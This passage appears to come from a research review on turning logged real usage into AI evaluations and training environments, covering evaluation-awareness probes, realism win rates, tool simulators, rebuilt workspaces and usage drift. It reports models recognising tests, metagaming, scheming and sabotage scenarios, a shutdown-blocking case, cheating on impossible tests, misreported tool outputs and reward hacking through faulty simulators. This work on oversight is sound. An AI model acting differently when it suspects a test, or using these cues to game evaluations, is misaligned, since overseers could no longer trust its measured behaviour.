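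That could mean models often notice tests silently, or that the probe detects something else. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) provides good evidence for the second explanation. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, flagged 94.5% of real user requests as tests once a model had rewritten them in a benchmark format such as multiple choice. It flagged none of the test items phrased as casual conversation. When the training data included both tests and real requests in both formats, false alarms on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. Even this probe may have learned to recognise particular datasets, because its training and test prompts came from the same four collections.

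Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing labels for when a model recognises a test. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign using ten probes and two newer methods for translating activations into words, but none did so reliably. The labels are themselves incomplete, though. With no special system prompt, the trained model marked 90.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but none of the harmful requests in the safety test HarmBench, even though the original model had voiced suspicion on 14.0% of those requests.

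A probe may also detect a distinction that has little effect on the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.86 across 35 open models, but adding the test-versus-real direction to the activations of three of them barely changed their behaviour. The evidence is mixed, because Heidari and colleagues found that the same method did make models voice more suspicion. For now, a low probe score is weak evidence that a model took a production-derived task for real use.

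### GPT-5.2 on real, replayed and standard tests

Williams and colleagues applied two of these measures, along with their search for metagaming, to GPT-5.2. They compared about 300,000 real conversations with replays and with six groups of standard tests.

| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Spoken suspicion of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
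| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The first column shows why replay is attractive. Suppose a model behaved well whenever a conversation looked like a test by this measure and misbehaved otherwise. It would pass almost every standard test while behaving well in only about one in 20 real conversations. In a replay, testers could see it misbehave in nearly 95% of conversations.

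Nearly all of the 26.80% in the spoken-suspicion column comes from a single scheming test about sabotaging safety evaluations. That test made up about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 scheming runs, and its rate was 43.68%. Eight of the other 14 scheming tests produced no spoken suspicion.

The comparison between real and replayed conversations has a serious limit, because GPT-5.2 wrote the original replies, generated the replays and judged both. In the replays, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier replies, whereas a candidate model would be continuing another model's and might notice that they don't sound like its own. In the forecasting study, GPT-5.4 voiced awareness of being evaluated in 2.7 per 100,000 replies when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, and in 2.2 per 100,000 in live traffic after release. This offers some reassurance, but the rates are based on only about five cases in the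 replay and 15 in live traffic, and they include only awareness that the model put in writing.

The match on the classification measure was also fairly likely from the start, because the judge saw whole transcripts, which in a replay are real up to the last reply, and it mostly cited the form of the request. A stricter test shows the judge one prefix with two endings, one real and one replayed. Williams and colleagues ran this test on coding sessions with simulated tools, and their best simulator came close to parity.

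All three rates were slightly lower in the replays than in real use. The differences are hard to explain by chance, even for spoken suspicion, where the rates correspond to about 54 cases in real use and 21 in the replays, from samples of nearly equal size. The replay environment may be responsible, since it also distorted some of the misbehaviour rates.

### Suspicion caused by the environment or by the task

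A model might suspect a test if Maria Keller's request arrives with a workbook that contains only one broken column, because real workbooks are messier. It might also suspect a test if the workbook is realistic but a hidden sheet shows that her employer is defrauding its customers, and the assistant has the regulator's email address, because this situation hardly ever occurs.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of suspicion environment-driven and the second task-driven. Better simulation can reduce environment-driven suspicion. Task-driven suspicion may be unavoidable in tests of rare, high-stakes situations. It does no harm if the test has the same mix of tasks as real use, because the model would then have the same suspicions after release. A uniform sample of logs has roughly that mix.

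To isolate the effect of the environment, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used ordinary tasks. They had a model summarise the task in each of their own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then ran these tasks in an artificial environment built on Petri, an open-source testing tool. In Petri, one model, the auditor, sets up a scenario for the model under test and simulates its user and tools. The researchers had intercepted Claude Code's requests to Anthropic's servers to find out how it worked, and gave the model under test similar instructions and tools. Finally, they showed models a real session and a re-created one and asked which was more likely to be a test.

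Most models did worse than chance, picking the real session as the test more often than not. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Even that may overstate how well it detects a fake environment, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while the re-creations each judge saw contained its own work. The judge could have used writing style as a clue.

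The same environment was much less convincing when the task was an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. Sonnet 4.5 found it more realistic than ordinary Petri 74% of the time, but every model the researchers checked could still tell these scenarios from real sessions. In their reasoning, the models often cited the high stakes. When reasoning before answering, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested 36.3% of the time, and the early Opus 4.5 did so 17.1% of the time. GPT-5 never did, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see its full reasoning.

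Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In five coding scenarios, the auditor asked Sonnet 4.5 to make a failing test pass without changing the test, which was impossible. Over 50 runs, the real material raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 cheated did not change significantly. Codebases less relevant to the scenario worked only slightly worse.

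For a separate, more open-ended debugging scenario, the researchers also analysed the judge's reasons when it correctly identified the test. It often described the transcript as "too clean", but did so much less often once the auditor had real material. It also cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure much less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. A replay would avoid some of these signs because a real person wrote the user's messages, but it can still go wrong when the candidate model requests a file or web page that isn't in the log.

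Real material hardly helped when the scenario was implausible. In one such scenario, the model under test learned that a newer model was about to replace it and had a chance to block the shutdown. With real material, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and believable raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

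In chat, the difficulty was instead that the auditor's messages were unconvincing. Kissane and colleagues gave it real messages from vulnerable WildChat users to imitate, but this helped only slightly. A developer with permission to reuse the logs can replay the original message rather than ask a model to write a similar one.

### Refined scenarios, real harnesses and real first messages

Ahlqvist and colleagues made Petri's scenarios more realistic by using more computation to produce them. In their method, called critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the model under test suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor rewrites the draft, and another copy of the model under test picks the more realistic of the two versions. In the main set-up, four drafts each go through two rounds of refinement, and a knockout tournament then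 selects one of the four results.

They also ran the model under test inside the harness of a coding product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. This made the system prompt, tool definitions and reminders genuine, but the auditor still invented the tool results. The table shows average realism win rates, with each model as its own judge.

| Model under test | 149 varied scenarios, ordinary Petri | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios, ordinary Petri | In a real harness |
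|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but most win rates stayed very low. Only the harness gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the harness's text from the transcripts before judging.

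In critique refinement, the same model gives the feedback, chooses the winner and judges the result, so the auditor may just be learning that model's preferences. To check this, Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the coding transcripts from Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those from GPT-5.5. Both methods still improved on ordinary Petri. A scenario could also become more realistic because it no longer tests anything. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the auditor followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73, but the win rate still rose in scenarios where the auditor had kept to its purpose.

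The experiment closest to a production-derived task began with 50 real Claude Code sessions donated by research fellows. The auditor received the first user message from each session and had to re-create what followed. The judge then compared the re-creation with the original session up to the user's second message, so the task was the same in both. Critique refinement improved on ordinary Petri for all four models, and using the real harness did so for three. But for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method reached a win rate of 20%, and combining the two gave no consistent gain over using one alone.

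A real request is therefore not enough to make a task look real if a model invents everything after it. This result is much worse than the near-chance accuracy in the study by Souly and colleagues, probably in part because the judges were newer. Judges differ widely. In a related experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, ordinary Petri had a win rate of 66% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the model under test and the judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. A task that passes as real with one model may not do so with a newer one.

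Results also depend on which real sessions the judge uses for comparison. When the judge compared each re-creation with all 50 real sessions instead of only the matching one, critique refinement scored 33.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and 27.1% for Opus 4.8. Differences between tasks presumably make the signs of simulation harder to see. The original session is usually available for a production-derived task, and comparing against it is the more demanding test.

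### Problems with the realism win rate

The order in which the judge sees the two transcripts can greatly change the result. In experiments from March and April 2026, Menon compared ten Petri transcripts with ten WildChat conversations, putting the test transcript first in half the comparisons and second in the other half. Sonnet 4.5 judged the test transcript more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second. With Opus 4.5 as the judge, the difference was 7 to 9 points. In one pair, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but took the same transcript for genuine research work when it came second.

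Suppose a judge picks the test transcript as the real one 20% of the time when it is shown first and 60% of the time when it is shown second. A researcher who uses only one order could report either that the judge usually spots the test or that the test looks more real than real use, depending on the order. This is easy to fix by using both orders equally often, which gives 40% in this example. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this in their comparison of matching sessions.

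Even when the order is balanced, judges' pairwise choices can also conflict with the scores they give individual transcripts. Menon had the judges score each transcript on its own from 0 to 10. No test transcript had a higher average score than any real one, so the scores predicted that test transcripts would win 0% of pairs. In balanced pairs, though, they won 4.4% to 7% of the time with Opus 4.5 as the judge, and 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5.

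Random guessing could produce a gap like this. If a judge spots the test in 40% of pairs and guesses in the other 60%, the win rate is 30%, even though the judge never had a reason to prefer the test. A high win rate can therefore come from a confused judge as well as from a realistic task. This makes the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues reported hard to interpret, since their main judge was also Sonnet 4.5. The rise from 4.6% is still good evidence of improvement, because the same judge scored both versions and their other two measures improved too. In a small pilot, Menon used the same kind of real material in shutdown and scheming scenarios, and Opus 4.5 spotted the test in all 50 comparisons, even when the test was in the favoured second place.

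Win rates don't always rank methods consistently either. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared re-creations of coding sessions, with Opus 4.7 as the model under test. Against the original sessions, re-creations in the real harness won 13.6% of the time and those from ordinary Petri won 15.8%. But when the judge compared the two kinds of re-creation directly, it chose the harness version 59.2% of the time. In 250 comparisons of individual tasks, they found 13 clear reversals of this kind. In all 13, the ordinary Petri version had beaten the real session in one presentation order and lost in the other, so order effects may explain much of the inconsistency.

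Menon recommends balancing the order and using the win rate alongside other measures. Using the strongest available judge also makes sense, because a weak one makes any task look realistic. Agreement between measures is better evidence than a high value on one of them, as long as the measures don't all depend on the same judge.

### Real conversations that look like tests

Models also mistake real use for tests. GPT-5.2 classed 5.38% of the real conversations in the sample, about 16,000, as tests. Williams and colleagues say many of these users were informally trying out what the model could do or wanted help with school assignments. Some of these labels are partly right, because a person who gives ChatGPT a riddle to see whether it can solve it is testing it.

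Models are also suspicious of harmful and odd requests. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another. It found the harmful WildChat conversations least realistic, those with vulnerable users more realistic, and the coding sessions most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations, the models voiced suspicion in about 1% of their replies. Before Donnelly and colleagues gave it special training, Qwen3.5-27B voiced suspicion of being evaluated in 9.5% of its replies to WildChat prompts.

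A developer should therefore want a production-derived test to arouse about as much suspicion as real use does, and arousing none would be unrealistic. Deleting every logged conversation that looks like a test would also remove many harmful and unusual requests, which are among the most useful for testing safety.

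## Rebuilding the tools and files around a logged agent session

A developer can replay an ordinary chat from its text because the old model had only the text to work with. An agent session also depends on the machine where it ran. When an agent runs a program's tests, the output depends on the state of the files, installed packages and services at that moment. The log records the output but only part of that state, and much of that state has changed by the time of the replay. One session can include hundreds of tool calls, each affecting what the agent does next.

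Giving the candidate model the real tools would make the replay more realistic but dangerous. Williams and colleagues point out that the harms they want to forecast, such as leaking sensitive information or making damaging changes, could then happen during the test.

### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues replaced the tools with a simulator, a language model that writes the output of each command the candidate model issues. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had run the original sessions and also served as the simulator, while GPT-5.5 was the candidate. They sampled only sessions for which they had the full state of the code, so the results may not carry over to sessions where the code is missing.

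The researchers gave the simulator four aids, the first of which is the original session. The simulator can return the logged result if the candidate repeats a logged call, or adapt that result if the call is only similar. It can also reproduce logged failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. The researchers think these may matter for safety tests because unexpected tool errors often lead to misaligned behaviour.

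The simulator also has a copy of the codebase in a container, an isolated environment for running software. The copy is at the commit (saved version) in use at the time and includes any files the developer had not yet put under version control. If a command needs no network or other outside state, the simulator can run it in the container and return the real output.

For other commands, it can search a database of tool calls and results from other sessions to see what a tool's output normally looks like. It also has read-only access to network services.

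### A command that the old model never ran

Suppose a programmer asked a coding agent why the nightly invoice export was failing. The old model read export.py, ran the tests, corrected a date format and ran the tests again. The new model reads the same file but then takes different steps.

| The new model's action | Best source for the result | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads export.py | Original session or codebase | Nothing, if the file is unchanged |
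| Searches the code for other uses of the date format | Codebase | Nothing |
| Runs the tests | Codebase | A package or local database may be missing |
| Counts unsent invoices in the company database | Read-only access | The count is today's |
| Deletes a stuck export job on the server | None | The simulator has to invent the result |

The old model never searched for the date format, but the simulator can run that search in the container and get a true answer. The old model did run the tests, and the log has two results for the same command, a failure before the fix and a pass after it. If the new model runs the tests before fixing anything and the simulator copies the second result, the output will wrongly show that the bug is gone. Running the tests in the container avoids this mistake, provided the container has everything the tests need. *Returning to Development States* (2026) explains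 that a checkpoint of the source code misses installed packages, database contents and running services.

Past calls show how the database formats the invoice count, but not what the count was on the night of the failure. Read-only access to the database returns a real count, but from a later day.

None of the four aids shows whether the server would have allowed the export job to be deleted, so the simulator has to guess, even though it can copy the wording of a success message from another session. If it reports success, it must also leave the job out of any list that the new model requests later.

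Invented replies are therefore hardest to avoid for actions that change outside systems, which are among the most important actions in a safety test. The test still has some value, because a grader can count an unauthorised deletion whatever the simulator replies. But the invented reply may affect whether the model then admits the deletion, hides it or tries to undo it.

If the replay continues for several turns, the user has to be simulated too. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays whole coding sessions this way, but its simulated user asks only for what the real user asked for in the recording. Keller's colleague, by contrast, would presumably have responded to the deleted job. Real users may also edit files or run tests themselves between messages, which the recording doesn't show.

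### How realistic were the simulated sessions?

Williams and colleagues used a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, to compare real and simulated endings. It saw one of each for the same prefix, in random order, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid that the researchers tested helped on its own, and the gains appeared to add up.

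The researchers had agents tune the simulator's and discriminator's prompts over eight rounds, alternately raising the simulator's win rate and strengthening the discriminator. This makes the test harder than one with a fixed discriminator, which a simulator could beat by learning to avoid a few known mistakes. The tuning also fits the simulator to one particular discriminator. Because both were based on GPT-5.4, they may miss the same unrealistic details, which tuning can't correct.

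The score also depends on whether the researchers improved the simulator or the discriminator last. If they improved the simulator last, the discriminator was never adapted to the simulator's final version. The researchers don't report which came last, or whether they kept the sessions used for scoring separate from those used for tuning. They also don't report a test with an independent discriminator, such as a stronger model or an engineer who uses these tools every day.

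GPT-5.4 produced the real ending and GPT-5.5 the simulated one, which should have made the discriminator's job easier because it could look for a change of style after the prefix. That the score was still near parity could mean that the simulation was very good or that the discriminator was poor at spotting differences. The result is good evidence that the aids help, but weaker evidence that a newer model would mistake the simulated tools for real ones.

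For forecasting, accurate misbehaviour rates matter more than convincing transcripts, so the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and compared how often it misbehaved in the replays and in the real sessions. OpenAI says the rates agreed "just about, within error bars". This is encouraging because poor environment fidelity had caused the largest errors in the ChatGPT forecasts.

But replaying a model on its own sessions is the easiest case for the simulator. GPT-5.4 is likely to repeat many of its earlier calls, so many of the results can come from the log. A new model will diverge from the log more often, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful when that happens. In the replays, GPT-5.5 showed more misalignment than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Some of that difference could be due to GPT-5.5 receiving more results that the simulator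 invented. The study can't settle this because it doesn't compare the replays with real GPT-5.5 sessions.

### Rebuilding files from the log alone

A developer may have only the log, without the original code that OpenAI had. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built a test of 129 tasks from about 20,000 anonymised coding-agent sessions from June and July 2026. Their recovery agents collect all the file content that appears in the log and undo the original agent's changes. The agents download public datasets where they can and write whatever is still missing to fit the surrounding code.

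The order of events in the log helps identify which software was already installed when the session began. If the old agent used a package before installing anything, the package belongs in the starting environment. If the agent installed it during the session, the new agent should start without it.

To check a rebuilt environment, Shi and colleagues rerun the old agent's tool calls in order. A model compares each result with the logged one and gives it a score $m_t$ between 0 and 1. The replay score is the average over the $n$ calls that it could compare:

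$$\text{replay score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t m_t$$

Recovery agents use the low-scoring calls to find and repair faults, usually in at most three attempts. In a trial of 143 sessions, 132 received a score, and the average was 0.9175. The average before repairs was 0.8192 among sessions scored both before and after. In a separate check, human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt workspaces (82.6%).

This check is sensible, but it covers only the old agent's path. If the old agent never opened customers.py, the rebuilt file could be entirely wrong without lowering the score. The check is therefore least informative where a new model diverges from the log.

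Shi and colleagues also excluded tasks that depend on missing private files, login-protected services or internal platforms that they couldn't reproduce. Keller's invoice export would probably have been excluded. They chose 300 candidate tasks that closely matched the mix of real requests, but the published measurements of that match describe the candidates before screening, which removed more than half of them. *SWE-Together* (2026) reduces the need for invented files by cloning the actual code repository at a fixed commit, in a sandbox so that saved passwords or a finished fix on the host machine can't leak into the task.

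### From recovered workspaces to training data

In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt workspaces on a much larger scale. They reconstructed 68,263 workspaces from about 360,000 agent runs and, after filtering, kept 37,273 that a model judged to contain enough context for the task. The runs came from public collections, so the tasks don't represent the traffic of any particular product.

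An agent invented about 87% of the files in the terminal-task workspaces. Replaying the logged file operations recovered an average of 2.9 files per workspace, and the agent then added whatever else the task seemed to need, which raised the average to 22.4. The share of workspaces with enough context rose from 40.2% to 93.5%. Wu and colleagues inspected 30 completed workspaces by hand and found no leaked solutions, but eight had substantial material that the task didn't need.

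The invented files were useful for training. A strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved the recovered tasks again, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B learned to imitate its solutions. The smaller model scored 52.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, when the training workspaces included the invented files, and 48.7% when they contained only the recovered files.

Training the model to imitate the original logs lowered its average score across two harnesses from 47.0% to 36.7%, while training it to imitate the new solutions raised the score to 52.1%. The teacher also changed, so better workspaces can't explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a log written by a weak agent is more useful for rebuilding a task than as an example to copy. All of this training was imitation, and RL requires more from the environment.

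### Resets and consistent state

A one-off test needs one continuation from each prefix. In RL, the model may attempt each task 16 times, so a single pass over a thousand tasks requires 16,000 fresh starts. A snapshot of the whole machine restores databases and services as well as code, but keeping a separate snapshot for every task takes up storage and slows start-up. *Change2Task* (2026) reduces this overhead by deriving many tasks from one maintained environment. Using live services avoids rebuilding them, but *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that they are expensive at scale and that network delays can destabilise training.

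The environment must also respond to the same actions in the same way in every attempt. Suppose a model makes the same correct repair in all eight attempts, but the simulated test program reports a failure in two of them and the grader relies on its output. Under GRPO, the six attempts graded as successes get an advantage of about +0.58 and the two graded as failures get about −1.73, so training both encourages and discourages the same actions.

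*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) addresses this by giving its tool simulator a record of earlier calls and answers for the same task. With 16 attempts of about ten calls each, the record has at most about 160 entries and fits in the simulator's prompt. But the same call should get the same answer only if the state is the same. If one attempt has deleted a file and another hasn't, reading that file should give different results in the two attempts.

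A simulator can easily lose state even within one attempt. For example, deleting report.txt may print nothing, but a later command to read the file must fail. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their simulator a separate record of the current state, along with rules and examples taken from past sessions. The simulator generates a result and any changes to the state, and a program checks them before they take effect.

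The researchers tested the simulator on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent playing the real game completed 93% of the tasks. With an ordinary prompted simulator it appeared to complete 97%, but only 3% succeeded when the researchers repeated the same actions in the real game. With the new simulator, it appeared to complete 88%, and 85% succeeded in the real game. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The prompted simulator accepted the command and kept its later responses consistent with that mistake, so the agent completed the task only in the simulation. The improvement was smaller in a science game, where success in the real game rose from 45% to 60%.

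### Simulators that reward the wrong behaviour

If the prompted simulator reports success for commands that don't work, a one-off test would give a misleading score, but RL would train the model to use those commands. The more often they earn a reward, the more often the model will use them. The simulator's output can look realistic even when it is wrong, so a test like OpenAI's discriminator may not catch the problem.

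Developers are already using language models as training environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phones. The developers used this model to simulate about 4,000 real-world environments for the agent OpenClaw, and RL in these simulations improved results on two agent benchmarks. Some of what the agent learned was therefore useful outside the simulator, though the benchmark gains don't show how much failed to transfer.

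Wang and colleagues measured that loss for the phone apps they recreated from recordings. In the real Meituan app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation screen. A version built with an earlier method switched the setting off immediately, yet it passed a test that checked only the final setting. A model trained on that version would be rewarded for stopping before it confirmed the change.

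To prevent this, Wang and colleagues work out the app's rules from all its recordings before any code is written, and leave a button inactive if the recordings give no evidence of what it does. A separate checker then replays each recorded session and compares the intermediate steps as well as the result. On 200 recorded sessions from ten apps, 91.1% passed every check. When the researchers used the system's own tests instead of comparing against the recordings, the figure fell to 79.1%.

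They then trained models in both versions and tested them on real phones. In simulation, the models improved by 16.7 percentage points with the recording-based checks and 17.7 with the self-checks. On the phones, the gains were 15.7 and 9.7 points, so the models trained with self-checks lost nearly half of their simulated gain.

Inactive buttons prevent false rewards, but they also restrict what a model can learn. If a model finds a valid route that nobody recorded, the real app would let it continue, but the imitation may not. For Keller's export job, the equivalent would be a simulator that ends the attempt at the deletion instead of inventing a result. That would be safer for training, but a safety test would no longer show what the model did next.

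## How quickly logged usage goes out of date

Even if a workspace is rebuilt perfectly, the logged request is still old. Suppose a developer logs Maria Keller's conversation in January to test a model due in April. By April she may be asking about tax forms instead of quarterly totals. The product may have a new system prompt, or a feature that edits several workbooks at once. A tax rate in her workbook may be out of date. And if the new model is reliable, she may ask it to check the whole file instead of pointing it to cell D14.

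Logged usage goes out of date when what people ask for, the product, or the world changes, and when people work differently with a better model. A developer can partly correct for product changes by replaying old requests with the new system prompt and tools, although the earlier assistant turns still come from a model that had the old prompt and tools. To account for changes in the world, the developer can update facts and expected answers. Newer logs show what people ask for now, but they can't show how people will adapt to a model that nobody has used yet.

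### How people adapt to a better model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a replay misses for this reason. In a December 2023 experiment, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce a target image by writing prompts for an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned some people to DALL-E 2 and others to the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had. The researchers later ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which amounts to replaying an old log on a new model.

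Let $Q(m, x)$ be the average similarity to the target when model $m$ receives prompts $x$. The full gain from the new model is then

$$Q(\text{new},x_{\text{new}})-Q(\text{old},x_{\text{old}}) = \big[Q(\text{new},x_{\text{old}})-Q(\text{old},x_{\text{old}})\big] + \big[Q(\text{new},x_{\text{new}})-Q(\text{new},x_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Replaying logged prompts on a new model measures only the gain from the model itself. Between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, that gain was 0.0084 on the similarity scale, about half of the full gain of 0.0164. The rest came from people writing different prompts, which were 24% longer on average with DALL-E 3. On DALL-E 2, those prompts did no better than the ones its own users had written. DALL-E 2's users therefore had little reason to write that way, and their logs were unlikely to contain such prompts.

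The one-half figure is specific to copying images in a single session, and the second bracket's estimate is fairly uncertain (p = 0.024). Adaptation could raise or lower the rate of misbehaviour.

Some evidence suggests that chat users adapt to new models too. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Most settled into a few habitual phrasings within three to five sessions. But when 246 of the users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first requests to GPT-4 differed in wording from their last requests to GPT-3.5 more than those last requests differed from one another. The comparison covered only the wording around each task, not the task itself. Users also chose when to switch, so the new model may not be the whole reason for the change. Still, the pattern suggests that logs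 can look settled until a new model is released and then change because of it.

### How much the use of assistants has shifted

Several measurements from 2025 and 2026 show large changes within months. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises an OpenAI study covering roughly the year to mid-2025. Anthropic (2026) compared a week of Claude conversations from February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, labelled 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from each of 2023 and 2025.

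| What changed | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT messages seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| ChatGPT messages about writing | 36% | 24% |
| Claude conversations about coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Claude conversations for personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Claude conversations on the ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| ChatGPT task prompts that leave the requested action unstated | 37% | 52% |

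The drop in coursework took only three months. Anthropic attributes part of it to winter holidays, so some coursework should return. Anthropic also reports that more casual users signed up from about February, and they may well stay.

Work can also move from one product to another. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in the Claude chat product and rose by 14% in traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, which includes much of Claude Code. OpenAI (2026) also thinks technical work is probably moving from ChatGPT to its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, but a developer who looked only at chat logs might conclude that people were losing interest in coding with AI.

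New features also change how people use a product. In November 2025, 52% of conversations with Claude were collaborative, up five percentage points, and Anthropic (2026) suggests that file creation, memory and customised workflows may have caused the rise. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, multimedia is the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, at 7.8% of messages, and a test built only from text would miss it.

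The change in wording is harder to interpret. In 2023 a user might have written "translate this to English", where a later user writes only "to English". The 2025 sample had more follow-up messages, which can leave more unsaid, but unstated requests also rose among opening messages, from 32% to 45%. Šekrst and Karlić can't tell whether people changed their habits or different people joined. They found the opposite trend in a preliminary sample from a forum about prompting techniques. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) read 30 pairs of earlier and later WildChat prompts and also found the later ones longer and more explicit. Whether prompts become more or less explicit seems to depend on whose prompts a researcher collects.

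A developer who looks only at the average prompt could miss that experienced users ask for quite different things from newcomers. People who have used Claude for longer write more demanding prompts, by almost one year of schooling for each year of use, perhaps because those who found it useful stayed. But the average prompt became slightly simpler between November and February, falling from 12.2 to 11.9 years of schooling.

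### Weekly variation under a single model

If use changes this quickly, rates of misbehaviour might change between model releases as well as when a new model comes out. Williams and colleagues checked this by comparing weekly rates in live ChatGPT traffic under GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its time in use. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. For the quarter of behaviours with the most variation, the rate changed more between models than from week to week.

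Some of the weekly variation comes from OpenAI, which updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while each model was live. If an update in the third week made the model more cautious, the rate would fall even if users kept asking the same things. A cleaner test would replay prefixes from different weeks with one model and one system prompt, so that only the prefixes varied.

Chance also affects the measured rates. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. At that model's rate for hate, 17.9 per 100,000, an average week would contain about five cases. Chance alone could easily produce three cases in one week and seven in another, making the rate appear to more than double. The comparison of medians has no stated correction for this, so it probably overstates how fast real use changes.

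The GPT-5.4 forecast used prefixes from 11 December to 31 January. The newest was almost six weeks old when the live check began in March, and the oldest was 15 weeks old when the check ended. The researchers chose a long window to get broad coverage and guard against seasonal effects. After seeing the weekly rates, they thought the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. They haven't tested this directly, and the possible gain for GPT-5.4 was limited because most of its largest forecast errors came from the replay environment.

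### WildChat as a stand-in for private logs

Outside researchers can't sample recent ChatGPT traffic. The best public substitute may be WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared by users in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To see how well such old data works as a substitute, Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations, regenerated the last reply in each with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in live traffic.

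Predictions based on WildChat had a mean multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is useful for someone with no other data, but not accurate enough to rank two models that misbehave at similar rates.

The difference between 2.44 and 1.75 partly reflects factors other than the data's age. WildChat users knew that their conversations would become public, and many may have left out sensitive matters. The conversations are also short, and the earlier assistant turns come from much weaker models. Given these factors, an average error only 1.4 times as large is a good result for data two to three years old.

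The WildChat predictions were much less reliable for failures linked to agents. Sheahan and Carroll put six behaviours in this group, including lying about tools, claiming to work in the background and calculator hacking. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few very large errors probably account for that number, because 95% of all the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Weaker predictions for this group still make sense, because a model has few chances to misreport a tool's output in a conversation that gives it no reason to use a tool.

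Sheahan and Carroll's post accompanies the paper by Williams and colleagues, but its figures differ slightly. The mean error for misaligned behaviours is 3.6 in the post and 2.5 in the paper, mainly because the post also covers two older models, o3 and GPT-5. The lists of behaviours also differ slightly. For example, the post includes biological risks and leaves out awareness of being evaluated.

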